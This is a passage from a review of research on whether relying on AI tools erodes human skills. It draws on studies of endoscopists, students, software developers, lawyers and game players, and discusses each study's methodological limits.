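Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer on scans when they expected AI support. If they are right, the change was in attention or disposition to think, and it might disappear once doctors had worked without the tool for a while. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed almost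 the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the growths the doctors missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones.

In a letter that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors had redirected their attention. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor might spend less time looking for them and more on checking that she has seen the whole lining of the colon, or on deciding which growths matter. That could be harmless or even useful, as long as doctors can still cope when the tool fails or misleads them. But the Polish study didn't measure how well doctors did these other tasks, so this explanation is also a guess. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice without AI and record aided and unaided performance separately.

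The Polish researchers became more cautious over time. When the study came out, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", because it occurred in several clinics and among most of the doctors. Four months later, in a reply to the letters, they described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for better trials to test whether the effect is real.

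### Later studies of endoscopists

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian study counted patients with at least one growth of any type measuring 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

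| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well at the end as at the start. Their odds of finding a growth at the end were 0.93 times their odds at the start, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. This range is consistent with a modest lasting loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The less experienced doctors found more growths while using AI. Their final unaided rate looks higher than their first, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

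Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains the difference. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI temporarily makes doctors less vigilant, the effect would appear in Poland and fade in Norway.

Other explanations are possible, however. AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian study also left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their final examinations came an average of about 17 months after those in the first phase, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes the group's results less certain.

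A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve at working without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Because the doctors continued to use AI for some patients, as they had in Poland, these results don't fit so easily with a temporary loss of vigilance, though three years is long enough for ordinary learning to outweigh a small loss.

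*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same study's results, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI tool as with it. It suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. If so, the tool would be making doctors' work worse while they use it, which a search for deskilling would miss. The study didn't assign patients to AI at random, so the two groups may have differed despite the researchers' efforts to match them.

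### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

The pilots and endoscopists could still do most of their work without automation. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm where the loss was more complete. For years the staff had relied on software to do the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm withdrew the software, they could no longer do the work themselves and had to relearn it.

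The researchers think that reliance and complacency reinforced each other. As the accountants relied on the software more, they paid less attention to what it was doing, checked its output less and did less to keep up their skills. The firm became complacent too. Workers and managers can both miss this kind of loss while the software keeps producing accounts. Macnamara and colleagues feared something similar for surgeons who operate with AI every week.

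The accountants' loss is the most obvious of the three, but a case study of one firm can't show how much skill each person once had. Some may have joined after the software arrived and never learned the work. The colonoscopy study measured performance before and after, but so much else changed in between that the cause is uncertain. The evidence on recovery is also uneven. The accountants relearned their work and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear lasting loss, but Casner and colleagues didn't test how quickly their pilots would improve with retraining.

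Automation took away different amounts of practice in the three jobs. The accountants had stopped doing the task and could no longer do it. The pilots had left most of the navigation to a computer, although they were supposed to follow along, and they made frequent errors. The endoscopists still worked unaided nearly half the time, and their detection rate fell by six percentage points, perhaps for other reasons. Skills declined more where people had lost more practice, as one would expect if lack of practice were the cause, but three such different jobs can't establish that it was.

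## How do people perform when an AI assistant is taken away?

When the Polish endoscopists began finding fewer growths, several things besides the AI tool had changed at their clinics, so the tool may not have caused the decline. Experiments on AI assistants can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets one, then testing everyone without it. But most of these experiments last about an hour or less, so they are better evidence about the first few minutes without an assistant than about the effects of using one for years.

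### Three experiments with fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report three experiments, with 1,222 people in total, in which an AI assistant was taken away. In the first, 354 Americans recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. Just over half of them could use a chatbot, GPT-5, for the first 12 problems. It already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone did the last three problems without it. The researchers had told people in the instructions that the chatbot would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

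Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The chatbot users also skipped more of these problems. But their group probably included a larger share of people who were weak at fractions. Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, in order to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, but someone with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. This check and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the chatbot.

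The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped anyone who solved none. The checks now removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The researchers also gave people working alone a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, then removed it before the test so that both groups lost something from their screens. The gap between the groups was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

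The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. People read two short texts and chose how one text's author would respond to the other text. They answered five questions either with or without the chatbot, then three more without it. The researchers counted any question answered in under five seconds as skipped, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
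|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though this difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment. The second experiment gives the more trustworthy estimate for fractions, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations (plausible range 0.03 to 0.36). That is a small effect by the usual convention, but people had used the chatbot for only about ten minutes.

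### Missed practice, less effort or a real loss?

The people without the chatbot spent those ten minutes practising on 11 or 12 fraction problems, and they saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, came from the practice set, which favoured anyone who had already worked it out. So the gap could mean that the unaided group improved, that the AI group tried less hard, that the AI group had become less able to do fractions, or some mixture of these.

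A real loss of skill is the least likely of these. Skills usually fade over weeks or months without practice, so ten minutes with a chatbot probably would not remove an adult's knowledge of fractions.

Lower effort probably explains some of the gap. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and the extra skipping could account for at most about half of the gap in each experiment, assuming people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. People can also try less hard without skipping, for example by guessing.

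Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After getting answers in seconds, they may find that ordinary work feels slow. They may also never discover what they could have solved alone. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either. Another possible explanation is that the instructions differed. In the second and third experiments, the researchers encouraged the people working alone to take their time and, for fractions, to use pen and paper, but gave no such advice to the people with the chatbot.

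In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid 124 university graduates for correct answers, which should have made them try harder. Each puzzle gave five clues that determined the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help available, then alone again. A correct solution earned one point, and each request for help, which revealed where one object belonged, cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. In the final part, each point was worth 18 cents.

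All three groups improved, with the number of objects placed correctly per minute rising by 1.95 among people who had no help, 1.66 among those with expensive help and 1.32 among those with cheap help. This order is consistent with help getting in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help was statistically significant only in a one-sided test that allowed a 10% risk of a false positive. In the final part, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

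These people were tested beforehand and had a reason to try, and their average performance didn't fall. That makes lower effort a more plausible explanation for some of Liu and colleagues' results, but the two tasks were very different. The puzzles were less familiar than fractions, so people had more room to improve, and the help was a single clue instead of a full solution. Of the 82 people who could ask for a clue, 33 never did.

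### Learning something new with an assistant

Other experiments have looked at people learning something new. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 1,000 high-school students in maths sessions that covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. All the students practised with their notes and textbook. One group also used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A second used GPT Tutor, a version of the same model that the researchers had set up, with advice from teachers, to give hints instead of solutions. A third group had no AI. The students then took an exam without any of these aids.

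Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the third group in practice and 17% lower in the exam (relative to the third group's average, not in percentage points). In PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says, "I wasn't expecting AI to harm student learning". The exam followed practice on the same part of the course, so the lower scores suggest that students learned less rather than lost maths they already knew. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani worries that students who use AI as a crutch won't build the skills they need to use it well later.

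Adults learning a skill for work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library for running several operations at once. All of them had at least a year's experience with the programming language, but none had used Trio. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. The developers with the assistant averaged about 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those without it.

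The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. While writing the programs, the typical developer without AI ran into three errors and the typical developer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people how the library works. That makes sense, since some of the errors involved the same ideas as the quiz, but the researchers didn't test it by varying the number of errors.

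According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, participants knew a quiz was coming, so the AI group had a reason to pay attention. The AI group also seem to have noticed that they had missed something, since they rated their learning lower than the other group did, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Macnamara and colleagues feared that AI users wouldn't notice such effects, but these developers gave their ratings after the quiz, which may have alerted them.

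In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of people's screens. Other online experiments could have the same problem. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other tools, and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators, but some may still have cheated. Cheating during the test would make the gap between the groups look smaller than it was.

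In some experiments, using AI has made no difference to what people could do afterwards. Riva and colleagues describe a randomised study of 117 university students in which ChatGPT improved their essays but had no significant effect on how much they learned or could apply elsewhere. Shen and Tamkin mention a study in which consultants with no technical background did data science with AI. Their new abilities vanished when they lost access to it, so the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Other experiments have found that people do better alone after learning with AI, so harm to unaided performance isn't inevitable.

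### Asking for answers or asking for help

After their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the chatbot. The table compares participants' answers with their scores on the final test. The last column shows how much each group's score had changed since the three easy problems at the start.

| How people used the chatbot | People | Solved | Skipped | Change in problems solved (percentage points) |
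|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 |

People who asked the chatbot for answers were the only group whose scores fell between the first test and the final one. Their 11-point drop is the closest these experiments come to showing a loss of ability, but the final test was harder. All three problems on the first test took one step, while two of the three on the final test took more. People who never had the chatbot faced the same harder problems and their scores held steady, perhaps because they had just practised. The average drop among everyone offered the chatbot was about 4 points.

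However, nobody assigned people to these groups. All four groups did about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but those problems are a poor measure of patience. The 37 people who ignored the chatbot practised alone, just like the people who never had it, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. They were probably keener or more careful to begin with. Those who asked for answers may have been less keen from the start, in which case the chatbot was not the only cause of their low scores.

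The developers' quiz scores followed a similar pattern. The four who had the assistant write all their code finished first, in about 20 minutes, and averaged 39%. Another four, who kept asking it to check or fix their code, took 31 minutes but averaged only 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65%, close to the average for people without AI. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and better programmers may ask better questions, so the differences may not come from how people used the assistant.

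Wu and colleagues tried to separate how often people asked for help from how long they thought first. They measured the share of time that each person spent working alone before the first request on a puzzle, and estimated how it related to improvement:

expected improvement = 0.67 − 0.53 × starting ability + 0.13 × share of time working alone

Someone with average starting ability who spent an average amount of time working alone would improve by 0.67. People who started out worse improved more. Those who worked alone for longer also improved more, although the plausible range for that effect (0.002 to 0.246) only just excludes zero. The number of requests made no difference once the researchers allowed for starting ability. A person who struggles with a puzzle for two minutes before asking for a clue may therefore learn more than one who asks at once. But people chose when to ask, so the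 quick learners may simply have preferred to work alone.

Bastani and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they decided which students got GPT Tutor, the chatbot that gave hints. During practice, those students scored 127% higher than the students without AI. In the maths exam, the two groups did about equally well. Holding back solutions therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm, although GPT Tutor's built-in advice from teachers may also have helped.

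### Brain activity while writing essays

In a much-debated study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. They recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and measured connectivity, which is roughly how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT users and strongest in the people with no tool. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later. The researchers called the harm from relying on AI in this way "cognitive debt".

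Most of these are effects of writing with the tool, and they aren't very surprising. Someone who lets ChatGPT write her sentences has less to do, and if she can't recall a sentence that she never thought of or read closely, she probably never learned it in the first place. Eighteen people came back for the fourth session, the only one that took ChatGPT away. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, while those who had used no tool now wrote with it. The former ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity in the alpha and beta ranges of brain-wave frequency, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement.

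The fourth session can't show that the ChatGPT users' brain activity had declined, because nobody had recorded them writing alone before they used ChatGPT. The people who had used no tool had already practised writing alone three times. Participants also wrote on topics they had seen before, and this familiarity may have affected the results.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the study would have needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They couldn't tell how the researchers had corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests, which would produce many false positives without correction. The original paper also reports contradictory results for the fourth session. In one place, the people who had stopped using ChatGPT quote their essays more accurately than those who had just started using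 it, and in another place less accurately.

Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than worse thinking. They also point out that people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tool. If every kind of offloading created a debt, using a search engine should have done some harm too.

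The original researchers are more cautious about their work than many of the people debating it. On the study's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they call the findings preliminary and warn that the results may not apply to other tasks. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna says that the study did not find "dumbness in the brain" and can't show whether regular use changes how people think in the long run.

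### Did anyone get worse, and for how long?

Only one of these experiments tested people long after they had used AI. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025), *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, in which undergraduates did coursework with or without ChatGPT. Those who had used it remembered less of the coursework when tested 45 days later. The surprise of losing the assistant can hardly explain the difference after that long. But the test measured memory, so it is evidence about knowledge rather than reasoning ability.

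The table sorts the experiments by whether people fell below their own earlier level or only gained less than others did.

| Experiment | Fall or smaller gain? | When people were tested |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first fractions experiment | Unclear, because there was no earlier test | Straight after AI use |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | A fall among people who asked for answers, but on a harder test | Straight after AI use |
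| Liu and colleagues, reading | Unclear, because the earlier test was a single question | Straight after AI use |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Smaller gain | In the same session |
| Shen and Tamkin | Smaller gain | Straight after AI use |
| Wu and colleagues | Smaller gain, but the evidence is weak | After a short break |
| Barcaui | Smaller gain in what people remembered | After 45 days |
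| Kosmyna and colleagues | Unclear, because there was no earlier unaided session | In a later session, within four months of the first |

The clearest finding is that people who were learning something new improved less if they had used an assistant. This is closer to failing to gain a skill ("never-skilling") than to losing one ("deskilling"), but it could still be serious if it happened in every lesson for years. None of the experiments measured whether people who were already good at something got worse after using an assistant for months.

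*PAUSE* (2026) provides longer-term observational evidence from 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. Students and schools changed in other ways during those years, so the analysis can't prove that ChatGPT was the cause. But it suggests that students outside the laboratory also gave up practice, and that this still hurt their performance when they later had to work alone.

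## When does a tool leave people better at working without it?

Some tools require their users to practise, and people can become good enough to put the tool away. The abacus is the best-known example.

### From a real abacus to an imagined one

On an abacus, each column of beads represents one digit of a number, and the user adds or subtracts by sliding the beads. Children who practise long enough can picture the frame instead of touching it. They move imaginary beads, often twitching their fingers, and read off the answer.

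In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner had Indian children who knew how to calculate on an imagined abacus do sums while repeating speech aloud. This disrupted them much less than American adults with no abacus training. The adults were probably calculating partly in words, and the children with a mental picture of the abacus.

Barner and colleagues (2016) ran a three-year trial with 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven at the start. They randomly assigned the children to either mental abacus lessons or the same amount of extra ordinary maths teaching. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but the lessons didn't improve working memory or other basic abilities. Children who began with better spatial working memory gained more, so the technique may not suit everyone.

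David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, calls the abacus a complementary cognitive artifact, a tool that leaves people more capable without it. He contrasts it with competitive artifacts, such as calculators and satellite navigation, which do the task for people and leave them no better at it, or worse. These labels describe a tool's effect on people who have already used it, so they don't predict what a new tool will do. They also fit some tools badly, since using calculators in lessons mostly didn't harm pupils' unaided arithmetic.

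An abacus user carries out every step by hand and sees the result of each one, while a calculator shows only the answer. This may explain the abacus's effect, because the user has something to picture later.

### Training with a machine and competing without it

Go and chess players train with engines, programs that choose moves and estimate who is winning, but must play tournaments without them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used an engine to judge 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The players' moves improved after engines overtook the best humans in the 2010s. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves tended to be good. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), a paper about AI and writing, mentions that elite players have said AI solutions inspired them.

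Some of the improvement could come from memorisation. A player who has learned an engine's first 20 moves by heart will play them well in a tournament, but may judge the 21st no better than before. Shin and colleagues found improvement even in moves that differed from the engine's choice, so memorised openings are probably not the whole explanation. But nearly all professionals had access to engines by then, so there was no comparison group, and other parts of their training may have changed too.

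Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka (2023) studied early chess computers, which reached players in some countries sooner than in others. Players with access to them improved, and the researchers think the machines stood in for human opponents, who were often scarce. Players still had to choose every move themselves, and they soon found out if a move was bad. The early machines were a poor source of openings to memorise, so practice is a more likely explanation for the improvement than memorisation.

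### Learning a new subject with ChatGPT

Students usually decide whether an AI assistant explains a subject or does the work for them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes report an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a short test without help. A week later they took another test and wrote a new essay, both unannounced and without help.

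Students who could use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21), though the later gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Students in the ChatGPT group also broke the rules more often during the first test. Excluding the rule-breakers reduced the gain on that test to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

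Contractor and Reyes also had an assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and group the students by how they used it. The table shows the difference between each group and the students who couldn't use AI, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| How students used ChatGPT | First test | First essay, with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later, without AI |
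|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain things (61% of users) | +0.34* | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| For both (27%) | +0.58* | +0.89* | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| To do the work (9%) | +0.29 | +1.50* | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage was gone. Only about 70 students used the ChatGPT accounts, though, so the bottom row covers roughly six people. Those students also chose to use ChatGPT that way, and may have cared less about the subject from the start.

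Contractor and Reyes offer a model of why the type of use might matter. A student gains knowledge from research (reading and searching) and from writing:

knowledge = a × research effort + b × writing effort

The terms a and b are how much she learns from each unit of effort in the two activities. An AI tutor raises a. If AI writes her essay, her own work no longer improves it, so she puts less effort into both activities.

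Suppose that a and b are both 1, that she values knowledge and a good essay equally, and that half of any extra knowledge shows in the essay. With these invented numbers, she gains 4 units of knowledge in the model without AI and 5.9 with a tutor that raises a to 1.5. If the tutor also writes the essay, she gains 3.3, less than she would learn alone. A student who cared only about the essay would learn nothing if the tutor wrote it.

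Everyone in the experiment had the same 35 minutes and little else to do. At home, a student could have AI write an essay in two minutes and spend the rest of the evening on something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

Their result isn't unusual, however. They pooled 14 other randomised experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test alone. On average, the students who had learned with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. The maths students who used the ordinary GPT-4 chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' experiment had the worst result of any group in the pool (−0.19). One of the longer trials took place in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone, where teachers used a guided version of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks,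 the pupils scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than those in ordinary lessons.

An AI tutor can also compare well with good teaching. Riva and colleagues describe a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which 194 physics undergraduates had one lesson from an AI tutor and another in a class built around active learning. The students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor around active learning too, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. A student working alone with a tutor can also ask a question whenever she gets stuck, which is harder in a full class, so individual attention may explain as much of the gain as AI does. The tests came straight after each lesson and so did not measure how well the students retained what they learned.

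### Learning from a finished example

In all of these cases the learner does much of the work, but Lira and colleagues found a gain where people did less. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised by rewriting a weak cover letter alone, some used an AI tool that rewrote it for them, and others didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

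People who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations that day and 0.41 the next. The tool users had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. When the researchers showed the design to 150 other people, nearly two thirds predicted the opposite result.

In another experiment, people who only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten improved as much as those who had used the tool, so most of the learning seems to have come from seeing the example. People who practised rewriting a letter alone had little to show them what a better one would look like, and a day later they did no better than people who hadn't practised at all. AI's advantage over this kind of practice doesn't necessarily contradict Jacoby's finding that people remember words better when they work them out, because Jacoby's participants could usually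 find the letters missing from each word.

The scoring may also have favoured AI. A language model graded each letter on the five principles that the tool's rewrites had just shown people how to apply. The difference was smaller when human judges chose which of two applicants they would rather interview. People who had practised with AI won 54% of these comparisons, and people who had practised alone won 50%. In a third experiment, the model gave AI users higher scores than people who had received comments and a rewritten letter from a professional editor, but the human judges had no preference between the two groups.

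### Law students and their earlier memos

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, tested about 100 students on an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the experiment. The students first wrote a memo deriving a legal rule from five sources, some with Gemini and the rest alone. Then, without AI, they all answered six closed-book questions and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a new case.

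Students who used AI understood the law no worse than the others, contrary to the professors' prediction, and they wrote better second memos. However, students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and the AI users' first memos, written with AI help, were better. This may explain some of their advantage. The closed-book questions are a better test of what students had learned, and they showed no harm from using AI but no gain either.

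### Support agents during an outage

Workplace studies can follow people for longer. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. According to Riva and colleagues, the assistant helped agents solve 15% more problems per hour on average, and 30% more among the least skilled and experienced.

When the system failed and the agents had to work without it, they kept part of their gains, which suggests that they had learned something from it. The system had been trained on the conversations of the company's best agents, so it showed new agents good replies to the problems they were dealing with that day. Outages are a realistic test because people are doing their normal jobs, but outages are short, and these results come from one company.

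### Patent lawyers after three months

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, report a randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Some of the lawyers had an AI drafting assistant for three months. Drafts written with the tool were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90 (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*).

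All the lawyers who reached the final test then reviewed and corrected patent drafts without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not, according to The Signal, a newsletter about AI. The gain came from senior lawyers, who scored 0.45 higher. Juniors, who had less than seven years' experience, had improved more than seniors while using the tool, but without it they did no better on average than juniors who had not used it. Their scores were also more spread out, with more good and more poor results.

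This contrast between seniors and juniors depends on very few people. A Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and seven of them had worked without AI. A simple comparison of those seven with the other 17 has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors, or lost a lot, and the trial might not have detected it.

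The trial was smaller than planned. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) registered it for up to 350 people, and Nordqvist reports that 91 of the 133 finished. Google paid for the research and supplied the tool, and six of the seven researchers worked there, though the people who scored the drafts didn't know who had used AI.

The final task was also reviewing, not writing. Lawyers who spend three months checking an assistant's drafts get plenty of practice at finding faults, so they might improve at that and still become slower at writing a patent application from a blank page.

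Autor told Fortune that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). The warning is reasonable even if the juniors' result is uncertain, because their drafts improved and neither they nor their managers could tell from those drafts what they had learned.

### Which features make the difference?

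These studies differ in subject, participants and tool, so comparing them can't show why some assistants help and others harm. Experiments that give everyone the same AI and randomly vary how they use it are more informative, and Contractor and Reyes found six. The table shows how each change in use affected later unaided scores, compared with using the AI without that change.

| What the researchers added | Effect (standard deviations) |
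|---|---|
| A structured sequence of prompts, in construction engineering | +0.78 |
| Written guidance on using AI | +0.22 |
| Hints instead of solutions, in school maths | +0.18 |
| Note-taking, in reading comprehension | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor that guides students in steps, in programming | No clear difference |
| Written guidance on using AI, in Esperanto | No gain |

The largest effect comes from an experiment with only 95 students in three groups. In the maths study by Bastani and colleagues, hints prevented a loss but didn't leave students better off than those without AI.

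Holding back the answer helped in maths, but a complete answer helped people write cover letters. Lira and colleagues suggest this is because a reader can see from a good letter how its writer applied the principles, whereas the final answer to a maths problem often doesn't show how to reach it. If they are right, an assistant should give complete answers only when they show the method. None of these experiments tested this directly by varying both whether people were given the answer and whether it showed the method.

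A tool can also help by steering learners into situations where they can improve, rather than by giving hints or answers. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes software that does this while sharing control of a simulated car. In two studies with 60 learners in total, unaided driving improved up to seven times as much with this software as with ordinary shared control. Learners who used it also had half as many collisions as people who practised alone.

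Lira and colleagues cite evidence that people learn more if they try a problem before using AI rather than after. Contractor and Reyes summarise a related experiment by Fischer and colleagues, in which 334 students in Berlin studied economics with a textbook. An AI tutor raised unaided exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations when students could use it throughout. When they had to read alone for ten minutes first, the gain was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. This shows that making people wait for AI isn't enough to improve their learning. It doesn't show that trying first is useless, because reading isn't the same as attempting a problem, and the delay also left students less time with the tutor.

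In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) had 14 statistics students think alone, then consult ChatGPT, then explain how their thinking had changed. Over a semester the students got better at statistics, as expected from the course, but their scores on a standard test of critical thinking did not improve. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the order mattered.

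Go players and early users of chess computers learned quickly whether a move was bad, and this feedback may explain their progress. In two randomised experiments, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese physics students AI feedback on their homework for five weeks. The effects on the final exam were small and not statistically significant. More feedback doesn't necessarily help, perhaps because students can read it without using it.

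**Prior expertise.** Researchers can't randomly assign people seven years of experience, so they can only compare people who have it with people who don't, and the two groups differ in other ways. Senior patent lawyers seemed to gain more, possibly because they could tell which of the assistant's suggestions were good. But Lira and colleagues found that weak and strong writers benefited about equally. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* found that less-educated adults kept some of their gains without AI, but the gap between them and better-educated adults remained. Expertise may matter most when the assistant is unreliable or the task has no obvious right answer, as in patent law.

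**Expecting to work alone.** Go players know they will have no engine in a tournament, so they have a reason to understand its moves. Contractor and Reyes's model similarly predicts that students who value knowledge more will be less willing to hand their essays over to AI. In their word-list experiments, Kelly and Risko randomised whether people were warned that they would have to work unaided, and the warning improved recall. None of the AI experiments described here varied whether people expected an unaided test. A warning may not be enough, since the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study knew a quiz was coming and still learned less with an assistant. They also had a time limit, and people in a hurry may take the answer even when they know they will need to understand it later.

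## Do heavy users lose the ability to reason, or the inclination?

People who rely heavily on AI might do badly without it because they have lost the ability to reason or because they have stopped trying. A lost ability may take months of practice to rebuild, but someone who has only stopped trying may do well again as soon as she has a reason to try.

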